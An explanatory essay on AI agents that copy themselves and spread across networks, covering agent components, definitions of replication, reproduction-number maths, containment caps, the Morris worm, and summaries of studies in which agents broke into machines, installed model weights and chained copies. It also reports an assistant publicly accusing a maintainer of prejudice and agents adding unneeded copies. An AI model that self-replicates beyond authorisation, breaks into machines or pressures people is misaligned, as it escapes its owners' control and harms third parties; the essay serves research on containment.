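# When an AI agent starts to spread: self-copying, propagation over networks, and containment

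## What an agent is made of, and what a copy of it needs

An AI agent is a language model together with software that runs the model in a loop, so that it can use tools and act over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent can read a mailbox, open a web page, write a file, check the result and carry on. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press report *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The lobster in the machine* adds that agents follow standing instructions and run without anyone prompting them.

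Software with these abilities may also be able to make another running copy of itself. Copying files, renting a server and installing a program are ordinary tasks for an agent, and an owner may have good reasons to ask for them. Replication means producing one more running copy, and spread means that the copies go on to make more copies, beyond what the owner authorised. How hard either is depends a lot on which parts of the agent have to be copied, because some are very large and closely guarded, while others are small enough to email.

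### The parts

An agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces more text. Everything the model learned in training is in its weights, which are large files of numbers called parameters. Muse Glimmer is one of the smaller models, built by Meta for agents that run all day on a person's own hardware. According to Intel, it has 30 billion parameters, which fill about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. Glimmer is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them. OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT-6 models on its own servers, so an agent that uses those models over the internet receives text but never handles the weights.

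Inference is running a model to get output. It uses memory and processors at every step of a task, so someone pays for that hardware as long as the agent is active.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It assembles the text that goes into the model, checks the output for tool requests, carries them out and feeds back the results. NVIDIA treats the harness as a separate layer from the model, the inference hardware and the "secure runtime" that restricts what the agent does. As evidence of how much this layer matters, the company cites its researchers' score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts agents into unfamiliar environments with no instructions or stated goal.

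Many people can use the same harness, but a handful of agent files make one person's assistant different from another's. OpenClaw is a free harness that people install on their own machines. *Agent workspace*, part of its documentation, lists these files: operating instructions, persona and tone, the assistant's name, a description of the user, notes on local tools, a daily log and a long-term memory. An optional checklist covers the "heartbeat" runs that happen without a message from the user. All of these files are plain text that the owner can edit, and the assistant writes to the memory files as it works.

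Tools are the actions that a harness makes available, such as reading and editing files or running programs. The agent files may contain advice about tools, but OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* states that this advice does not control which tools exist. The owner's settings control that, so an owner who wants to block an assistant's access to something has to change those settings rather than just add an instruction to the agent files.

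Last come the credentials: the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder into an account or a machine. OpenClaw stores them in a different folder from the agent files and advises owners to keep secrets out of any backup. A backup made that way holds the assistant's character and memory and none of its keys. Start a second assistant from it on another computer and the newcomer will have the user's name and preferences at hand, but it will not be able to open the user's mail until it gets credentials from somewhere. (On the original machine the two folders may sit side by side, and a folder is not a lock.)

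### One request, start to finish

Suppose a woman runs an assistant on OpenClaw and messages it over WhatsApp. The television she bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and she wants the difference back. The errand is realistic, since OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* uses nearly the same case to advertise the company's own assistants.

Her message arrives at a gateway, the part of OpenClaw that connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack and other messaging services. If the message starts a new session, the harness puts the agent files before it, trimming any that are too long. The harness then sends the text to the model she has chosen, which may run in a company's data centre or on a computer in her house.

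The model returns text that includes a request to search her mailbox for the receipt. The model can't search a mailbox itself, so the harness does it with her mail credentials, adds what it found to the text, and runs the model again. In the next round, the harness opens the shop's page on price matching, and in the one after that, the model writes a refund request. If she has set things up cautiously, the harness waits for her approval before submitting the form. It may then record in the memory file that the shop owes her money, so that a session next week starts with that information.

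She can interrupt a task while it is running. By default, OpenClaw adds her new message to the current task, which can prevent steps that have not started, but tools already running will finish. She can also have OpenClaw abort the run when a new message arrives.

The loop is not specific to refunds and would work just as well if she had asked for a second assistant on a rented server. A copy needs a machine, a harness, a set of agent files, inference that somebody pays for, and credentials for anything it does beyond talking. The harness is a free download and the agent files are a few pages of text. The machine, inference and credentials are harder to get, and getting them is most of the practical difficulty of copying.

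### Assistants that their maker hosts, and assistants that their owner runs

A personal assistant is an agent that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. OpenAI and Meta run two of the best-known, Dots and Muse respectively, as services.

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to its $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, for *Fortune*). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. It keeps working after the user closes the app and will soon have its own email address, according to Keverenge (2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A dot can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and purchases through ChatGPT's wallet need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026,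 *Dots opens up*). None of these reports gives the number of users.

Dots also show that an assistant is only loosely tied to any one set of weights. An OpenAI executive had called dots "compute-heavy", and in November the company began sending different tasks to different models to save computing power, though the user still sees the same dot. Forlini writes that one of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

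More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number who rely on it every day could be much smaller. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, the assistant can reach apps for email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, and users choose which ones to connect.

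Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes several barriers around it. Credentials are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The user must confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something. If these barriers work as described, a Muse that tried to copy itself would have no passwords to take with it and would have to get its files past the Sentinel. However, this is Meta's description of its own design, and the announcement reports no attempts to break it.

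OpenClaw, the other kind, is an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to several messaging platforms, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools. It began as a weekend project, and Fox Business reports that it was the model for Muse. The foundation that now looks after OpenClaw says 4.5 million new "claws" are created every week. Each claw is one assistant, and one owner can create a dozen. The figure also doesn't show how many are still running a month later. An OpenClaw assistant can reach only the accounts that its owner has connected or that the machine it runs on can access.

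People choose to run their own assistant largely for privacy. With a hosted agent, according to TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*, all files and prompts pass through servers the user does not control. But central hosting also makes spread easier to contain. A company that hosts ten million assistants can limit what all of them may send and switch them all off in an afternoon, which no company could do if they ran on ten million home computers.

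Willison describes a small case of this kind, in which an OpenClaw assistant with an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a change to a charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the assistant replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. GitHub could have closed the account, but the program would have kept running wherever its owner had put it.

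The two arrangements overlap somewhat. An assistant that runs on a home computer but sends its text to OpenAI or Anthropic for inference still depends on that company, which can refuse to serve it. An assistant avoids depending on any outside company only if it runs an open-weight model on the owner's own hardware. For hosted assistants, Meta plans a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key that encrypts the whole machine, so Meta would be unable to look inside, though it could presumably still turn the machine off.

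### Four things that can be passed on

When people speak of an agent "copying itself" they may mean any of four things.

- An agent can copy the whole model, weights included, to another machine and run it there, something researchers have had agents try in closed test networks.
- It can copy its agent files alone and start them on a fresh harness that gets its inference from the same model or a different one, provided it has the permissions this takes.
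- It can put out an instruction, in a message or on a page or in a shared file, that another agent reads and adopts as its own.
- It can make a request that a person carries out, so that human hands do the copying.

The loads range in size from a paragraph of text to a capable model's weights, which take up at least tens of gigabytes. They also differ in what the receiving end has to supply. An agent that adopts somebody else's instruction already has everything else a copy needs, including a harness, a paid source of inference and its owner's credentials.

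### Worms, viruses and botnets

Computer security specialists have dealt with self-copying programs for decades and have terms for them. A virus is code that attaches itself to a file or another program and copies itself when somebody opens or runs it. A worm spreads from computer to computer without anyone having to do this. A botnet is a group of infected machines that one operator controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Operators use some worms, but not all, to build botnets. Any of these grows only while each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody stops it. This average is called the reproduction number.

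The malicious software behind most of this history tries only what its author decided on beforehand. If it relies on a flaw in one version of a program, it fails on a machine that has a different version. Defenders who have taken one copy apart know roughly what the others will do. An agent, by contrast, can work out an unfamiliar machine by looking at what is there, reading error messages and trying something else when an attempt fails. The same ability lets it get through a shop's refund page it has never seen before. NVIDIA, discussing agents that ran for a long time with reduced safeguards, says the capabilities that let an agent solve problems creatively can also lead it to paths not anticipated in its instructions.

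A classic worm can be a very small program, and it runs on whatever processor it lands on. An agent is more flexible, but it needs inference for every decision, so it must either stay connected to a provider, who can see the traffic and close the account, or find hardware that can hold the model's weights.

By 2023, safety researchers were discussing a version of this problem called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model acquires money and computing power, copies itself and adapts to obstacles, with no person in charge of it. Much of that early discussion was about copying the whole model, including its weights. Personal assistants that consist of a few text files on a free harness came later.

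## When copying becomes spreading

Owners often copy their agents, and doing so rarely harms them. Backing up an OpenClaw assistant means copying its files. A company whose service is busiest at noon may start copies of the same agent on more servers, then shut down the extra copies in the evening. Many harnesses let an agent hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a fresh run of the model with a narrower task, which normally stops when the task ends. A definition of spread that included all of these cases would be too broad to be useful.

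Spread, as opposed to ordinary copying, has to meet three tests:

- The copy runs without the original.
- The copy can make further copies.
- The owner can no longer list every copy and stop it.

A backup on a disk doesn't run, and a sub-agent usually depends on the session that started it. The extra servers do run on their own, which is why the company wants them, and with the right permissions the agents on them could start more. But the software that manages the servers keeps a list of them and can shut each one down. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford recalls that researchers at Xerox PARC deliberately built self-spreading programs in the late 1970s to do useful work across cooperating machines, and named them worms. Some people later refused to call the destructive program of 1988 a worm because the name had such harmless associations.

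The hardest thing to check is whether the owner can still list every copy, because a copy can matter even when it isn't running. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a commercial coding agent list every tool its harness offered in one session. Six of the 143 tools could start another agent, and a few could schedule a run for later. An owner who inspected such an agent while it was idle would find nothing to shut down, even if its next run was already scheduled. The inventory covers a single session and relies on the agent's own reading of the tool descriptions, but the problem with idle agents doesn't depend on the exact number of tools.

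*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would require every agent that another agent creates to be registered at the moment of its creation, since agents copy too fast for anyone to decide case by case. This would work for copies made through the approved route, but the register would miss copies made in breach of the rule. The only remedy the proposal suggests for these is that registered agents report any unregistered ones they meet.

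### Published definitions

Spafford (1989) defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and puts fully working copies of itself on other machines, which covers most of what later writers wanted in a definition. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, applied much the same idea to agents. They define self-replication as an AI system creating, by itself, a separate, running copy with the same functionality on a device it can access, regardless of who owns the device. They add that the copy must survive if the original stops, and that it could copy itself in turn because it has the same functions.

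*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is more specific about what is copied. It defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica onto other machines or clusters without human supervision, by copying its weights, its application code and the software environment the code runs in. The definition excludes uncontrolled propagation, which the paper treats as the risk that may follow.

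*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and gives a good reason to keep the two apart. Its agents had the job of keeping a busy service fast, and starting more copies is a normal way to do that. Two of the models started a new copy in every trial, so a table of replication success rates would rank them equally. But one of them made more copies than the job needed every time, while the other never did.

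The Shanghai definition requires copying the weights, though, so an assistant that copied its agent files to a rented server and carried on there with one of OpenAI's models would not have replicated. Pan and colleagues explain that they mainly tested models whose weights they could download because, when a company shuts down the server behind a closed model, the original and the copy both stop. That is a fair point about who can stop the copies, but it doesn't affect whether a copy can run without the original or make more copies. An assistant of this kind might do both for as long as the company kept serving the model.

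*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard test tasks, adds persistence, meaning that replication has to last and recur in different computing environments. It grades copying from 0 to 5. At level 0, an agent duplicates a file in its own folder, and nothing new runs. Level 1 is a new process on the same machine, level 3 is a transfer to a remote machine, and level 4 is propagation across a network. Such a scale is useful for tracking progress, but a claim that a model "can self-replicate" means very little unless the reader knows the level.

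METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls replicating agents "rogue" if no human or human organisation controls them. All the definitions on this list require replication to end in a working copy, and those written for AI agents also require that no person carries out the steps. They differ on whether the weights must move, whether a second machine must be involved, and whether loss of control is part of the definition or a possible result.

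*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety group Palisade Research, distinguishes propensity (whether a system seeks to replicate) from capability (whether it can succeed if it tries). An agent causes no outbreak if it never tries to copy itself or if every attempt fails, so spread depends roughly on the product of the two.

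### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R for short, is the average number of new copies per copy. In the simplest case,

R = attempts per copy × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The number of attempts covers a copy's whole lifetime, so if the copy tries at a steady rate, stopping it in half the time halves R. Propensity mainly affects the number of attempts, and capability mainly affects the chance of success.

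Suppose each copy makes 20 attempts to copy itself and 4% of them succeed, so R = 0.8. One agent then makes 0.8 copies on average, the next generation averages 0.64, the one after that 0.512, and so on. The average total is 1/(1 − R), or 5 copies, counting the original. Some lineages will grow larger than this and many will stop at the first agent, but all eventually die out.

If 6% of attempts succeed instead, R = 1.2. The tenth generation will have about 6 copies, and the fiftieth about 9,000. An increase of two percentage points in the success rate, which few monitoring systems would notice, is the difference between a total of five copies and growth with no built-in limit.

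When R is above 1, growth is possible but not certain, because the first agent may fail in all 20 attempts. Mathematicians have studied such branching processes since Watson and Galton's work of 1875. A lineage started by one agent dies out only if the lineage of every copy it makes also dies out. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution (a good approximation when there are many independent attempts with a small chance each), the chance q that the lineage dies out satisfies q = e^(R(q − 1)). For R = 1.2, the solution below 1 is about 0.69, so roughly 69% of lineages started by one agent die out even though the average number of agents is growing. With ten separate starts, the chance that all of them die out is only about 2%. Seeing one or two agents copy themselves a few times and then stop is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

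Real spread is also uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced an infection that passed between agents through the work they shared. Among the agents infected early enough to pass it on, 43% infected no others, and the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Such unevenness makes early extinction more likely at the same R. Suppose nine in ten copies make no further copies and the tenth makes twelve. The average is still 1.2, but now about 97% of outbreaks that start from a single copy die out, and the few that survive grow quickly at first.

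A defender can end growth without blocking every attempt. Blocking a share s of the attempts that would have succeeded reduces R to R(1 − s), which equals 1 when s = 1 − 1/R. That share is 17% at R = 1.2 and 67% at R = 3.

| R | Average outcome from one agent | Chance that a single start dies out | Generations to double | Share of attempts to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 copies in all | 100% | never | none |
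| 1.2 | about 6 copies in the tenth generation | 69% | 3.8 | 17% |
| 2 | about 1,000 in the tenth generation | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | about 59,000 in the tenth generation | 6% | 0.6 | 67% |

Takashita applied the same mathematics to a harness that approves or refuses each request to start another agent. If every agent makes eight requests, the threshold is an approval rate of one in eight. In simulations, no population reached 100,000 agents when each agent started an average of 0.9 new ones, just below the threshold, but 21% did when the average was 1.1, just above it. With eight requests per agent, even refusing 80% of them leaves R at 1.6, which is still above the threshold.

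Takashita concludes that above the threshold refusal is "insufficient" and that only a cap on the total number of runs contains the population. The claim about refusal is too strong, because refusing more often lowers R. The cap worked in every simulation, even at R = 2, where nine in ten populations escaped without one. That result was almost guaranteed, because the cap was 4,096 runs and escape meant reaching 100,000 agents. A cap is still a good idea where it is available, but it requires something outside the agents that counts every run and can block the next one, so it is available only to an owner who can still stop the copies.

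A single R can mislead when agents are of different kinds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works through an invented case with two groups: networked agents that can write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents that read some of what the networked ones produce. On average, each compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. The combined R (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of these rates) is 1.09, so the number of compromised agents grows. Someone who measured only within the groups would wrongly conclude that both were safe, because both of those rates are below 1.

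Agents also adapt, so any measured success rate becomes outdated. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) applies the R = 1 threshold to faults in software that agents write. It points out that an agent can respond differently to the same connection after a failed test or a new message, and can create new routes. If a defender blocks 17% of attempts and the agents find a way around half of the blocks, R rises back above 1.

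### How fast

R alone doesn't determine how quickly a population grows. Growth also depends on the generation time, the average time between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes. The doubling time is the generation time multiplied by ln 2/ln R. At R = 1.2, a population doubles every 3.8 generations, which is under four hours if a generation takes an hour and almost four weeks if it takes a week. Both outbreaks need the same share of attempts blocked, but people have more time to decide how to respond to the slower one.

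In the trials by Air and colleagues, making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is worrying, but the growth can't be extrapolated literally. Ten days of hourly generations at R = 1.2 would give about 10^19 copies, far more than there are computers to run them. R would fall long before that, as more copies reached machines that were already infected or could not hold them. A value of R therefore describes the start of an outbreak, while its possible size depends on the supply of suitable targets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports R separately for early and late infections for this reason.

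### Why a laboratory success rate is not a forecast

Putting a success rate from an experiment into the formula can give a misleading R. One of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested produced a working copy in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Twenty attempts at that rate would make R almost 7, enough to cause a serious worldwide problem within days.

The calculation is wrong because the researchers supplied the target. They named the machine to attack, made sure that the agent could reach it, gave it one easy flaw and no defences, and provided hardware large enough for the model. The one-third chance of success applies under those conditions. Outside the laboratory, an agent has to find such a machine first, so the chance in the formula is the chance that a machine is suitable, times the chance of getting in, times the chance that the copy then starts and works.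 If one machine in a thousand were suitable (an invented figure), twenty attempts would give an R of about 0.007. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. Pan and colleagues likewise gave their systems access to the device that would receive the copy.

A laboratory rate can also lead us to underestimate R. The number of attempts need not be twenty, and with the same invented figures, 3,000 attempts per copy would bring R to 1. Air and colleagues did not tune their harness or train any model for the task, and they expect the number of suitable machines to rise. So a laboratory rate sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on R in the world, though it does show that one factor in the product is no longer close to zero. METR judged in 2024 that there seemed to be no decisive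 barriers to rogue agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. This may be right, but it is a judgement about obstacles, not a measurement of R.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at MIT. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on the appeal of his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to expose weak security with a program that would spread widely, take up little of each computer's time and not interfere with normal use.

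Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. Morris therefore had the worm ask each computer whether it already held a copy and, if the reply was yes, not copy itself there. Because he worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a yes, he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that reply. He also relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would stop any copy running on them.

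Once most of the machines within reach have the worm, nearly every machine a copy checks replies that it is already infected, and one time in seven the copy installs a new copy anyway. A copy that gets seven such replies before its own machine shuts down therefore replaces itself, on average. If copies average more than seven, R is above 1, and they accumulate on machines that already have some. One in seven may have looked cautious to Morris, but he had underestimated how often the copies would check each machine, and computers filled up with copies and crashed.

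Spafford gives estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines, or 5% to 10% of the internet at the time. *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's anniversary account, uses the upper figure and says the worm reached it within 24 hours. Morris saw early on that something had gone wrong. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Although Morris knew exactly how the worm worked, he could not stop it on the night he released it. Researchers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures ready in under twelve hours, but these were also slow to reach other sites, partly because some had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

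Morris meant the worm to enter computers where he had no account and to be hard to kill. By the court's account of the design, he did not intend to stop anyone's computer from working. The court held that this made no difference, because the statute required intentional access, not intentional damage. It upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

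An agent's owner could make the same kind of mistake without breaking into anything. "Keep this service available" is a sensible instruction, but whether it leads to two copies or two hundred may depend on a retry rule that nobody considered carefully. Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a closed test cluster, where some agents given a similar instruction kept adding copies that didn't help solve the problem.

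### Is copying itself the harm?

One might object that the focus on copying is misplaced, and that rules and defences should deal with what agents do rather than how many there are. An idle copy of an agent on a server only uses some electricity, while a single agent that never copies itself can commit theft, fraud, sabotage and the other harms people care about. The worms at Xerox PARC copied themselves and did useful work.

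This is partly right, which is why the tests for spread include the owner's loss of control. If the owner can list the copies and stop them, their number mostly affects cost. But copying can sometimes cause harm directly. The Morris worm, for example, did its damage by overloading computers with copies of itself.

The more general reply is that copying changes whether people can stop the other harms. Air and colleagues note that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled". Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding and stopping any given copy. Their chance of stopping every copy is 37% if there are 100, and about 1 in 23,000 if there are 1,000. If R is still above 1, a single surviving copy may restart the spread.

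These figures apply only if each copy is a separate problem, which isn't the case when one company supplies inference to all the copies and can recognise them. The reply is therefore strongest for copies that carry their own weights and run on hardware owned by many different people.

The same applies to mistakes unrelated to crime. If an owner finds that an assistant has been giving bad medical advice because of a line in its memory file, the owner can correct that assistant in a minute, but correcting a thousand copies of it requires knowing where they all are.

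## Copying the whole model

If an agent copies its weights when it copies itself, no AI company can cut off the copy. Copying the whole model this way has five stages. First, the agent has to reach another machine. Second, it has to gain the ability to run software there, by renting the machine, using access that somebody already gave it, or breaking in. Third, it has to get the weights onto the machine, either from its own disk or from a public download site. Fourth, it has to start inference, which means installing the software that runs the model and getting answers from it on hardware the agent may never have used. Fifth, the copy has to repeat all of this on another machine, with nobody there to restart it.

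An agent must get through all five stages to copy itself, so its chance of success is the chances at each stage multiplied together. An agent that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes all five about 33% of the time. At 95% per stage, it completes all five about 77% of the time. Modest improvements at each stage can therefore greatly increase the rate of complete copies, and testing only one or two stages can make an agent look much closer to replication than it is.

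An agent that runs on a closed model has no weights to copy, so researchers have such agents install an open-weight model instead.

### Tests with the door already open

METR, then called ARC Evals, published an early set of tests in 2023. Four simple agents, built on the commercial models of the time, attempted twelve tasks that involved gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to unfamiliar problems. They completed only the easiest tasks. METR warned that this result did not rule out agents succeeding in the near future.

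In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models of around 70 billion parameters had made complete copies of themselves, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine. In their larger 2025 study, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. The smallest model to succeed had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

The task was made easier by giving the agent access to the machine that would receive the copy. It only had to install the software, without finding a target or breaking in, so "11 of 32" should not be read as a count of systems that could escape. Installing a model can still be difficult, however. When later researchers made agents break in first, several strong models took over the target almost every time and then failed at the installation.

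Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute instead tested the components of self-replication separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, published in 2025, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, replicating onto new hardware, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded on many components and were improving fast.

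The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any one of ten tries worked. If tries are independent, a 7% success rate per try is enough to score above 50%. Ten tries is generous if an agent's first mistake sets off an alarm, but an agent working unnoticed may get ten tries or a thousand.

Air and colleagues report that the self-replication capability the institute measured in AI systems rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also point out that RepliBench scores the skills separately, so it leaves open whether an agent could combine them.

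### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues had agents carry out the whole process in a single run. Each run used two machines on a closed network. The agent worked from one, which held the weights, and the other ran a website with one weakness the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the weakness, use it to take control of the second machine, install a model and a harness there, and check that the model replied. The team did over 1,000 runs, with four kinds of weakness and 22 wordings of the instructions, and tracked each run through eight milestones.

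The Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen agents installed their own weights. Percentages are shares of the runs in which the agent did not refuse, except in the last column.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Weights in place | Copy replied | Copy replied, counting refusals as failures |
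|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 of 127 | 91% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 15% |
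| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |

All six commercial models broke in more than 90% of the time, including the ones that never produced a copy. The difference between Opus 4's 6% success rate at copying itself and Opus 4.6's 81% comes from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights, and in 26 runs it started the software that serves the model, but the model replied in only six of those. Opus 4.6 overcame both problems. GPT-5 got the weights in place in 20 runs but never started the model.

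The open-weight models had more trouble gaining access. Qwen3.6-27B failed to find usable credentials in 20 of its 48 runs. When it did find them, it nearly always transferred the weights, but 11 of the 27 runs that got as far as starting inference failed at that step.

Qwen3.5-122B often failed between the break-in and the copying. The researchers had split the open-weight models' task between two agents, one to break in and one to do the copying, because a single agent ran out of room in its context window. In half of the 30 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target, the second agent never got started.

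Air and colleagues blame most failures after this handover on lack of space and transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". I would not rely on that distinction.

An agent that runs out of room has failed to copy itself, but a better harness might fix this without any change to the model.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both had a rate of 33%, and the researchers describe the smaller model as matching the larger. This comparison is weak because the models used different harnesses and, with 48 and 36 runs, their true rates could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 50%. The comparison between Qwen3.5-35B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B is cleaner because they have the same number of parameters and did the same job on the same hardware. From the older model to the newer one, control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, and complete copies rose from none to 13%.

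Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but less so for predicting what it will do when asked, because GPT-5.4 refused the task in more than half of its runs. For open-weight models, refusals offer little protection anyway. Air and colleagues found them inconsistent across wordings, and anyone who holds the weights can train them away.

The 81% also covers only one generation of copying. Opus 4.6 did the work, but it copied a Qwen model that had succeeded in only 19% of its own runs, because a closed model that spreads an open one does not pass on its own skill. Air and colleagues reasonably present the commercial results as an estimate of what open-weight models may reach as they catch up.

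### A chain of copies

A copy that can answer a question may still be unable to copy itself. To test this last stage, the team saved machines on which an agent had installed a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, started that copy, and directed it at a new target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, the copy succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. Including refusals, the third step succeeded in 6 of 421 runs. When the copying agent had to launch its successor without help from the researchers' software, 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy.

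The best-known result used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave an agent on the first machine one instruction and left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, while the last copy was working and able to continue.

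This proves that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as the first step did in the model's trials, a chain of three would work about one time in 27. Each copy also had its next target already set up, under a name it knew. But the copies met the first two tests for spread, because they needed nothing from the first machine once they were running and they made further copies. The owners could still list every copy, since they had rented all four machines.

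In some runs the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it onto the target instead of transferring the weights, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Guarding the local copy of an open-weight model therefore does not keep the weights from reaching another machine.

Money was not a major barrier. The hardware for Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and for Qwen3.5-122B for $5 to $8. The availability of hardware was a tighter limit, because the larger model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), and few machines on the internet have even one.

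### A worm on an invented company's network

An agent in the Palisade trials faced one target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a whole network and let it choose its targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, simulated a company's network with 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers and workstations, Windows machines, and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one known flaw, careless setting or weak password. The agent started on one machine and ran for seven days without human help, and the researchers repeated this 15 times. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers have withheld the model's name and much of the design.

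They scored three tasks. The agent correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts. It gained an administrator's control in 44%. On machines it controlled, it set up a running copy of itself 88% of the time. In an average run it took control of 23.1 machines and put copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network, and the longest line of descent ran to about five generations. (The paper gives the share of the network under the agent's control as 73.8%. That is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found; divided by 33 machines it is 70%.)

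The worm took over most of the network despite a success rate of only 44% at this task. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable approach, but then wrote code that didn't work. Another copy later tried again with a fresh line of reasoning. If each try had an independent 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 82% after three tries and 94% after five.

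The tries were not really independent. After a week of attempts, the model had still not broken into about ten of the 33 machines, so some must have been too hard for it however often it tried. These machines also lower the 44%, because each adds many failures, while an easy machine is broken into quickly and adds one success. Retrying helps most with machines of intermediate difficulty. The copies also cooperated by dividing up the targets and sharing the passwords they found, so a break-in on one machine could give them access to another.

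Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them with too little support. They think these models can reason well enough to plan an attack and mainly lack knowledge, which a good harness can supply as needed. They tested this on three extra machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When given the published information about the flaws, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that takes weeks to install updates would be exposed to this kind of worm for most of that time.

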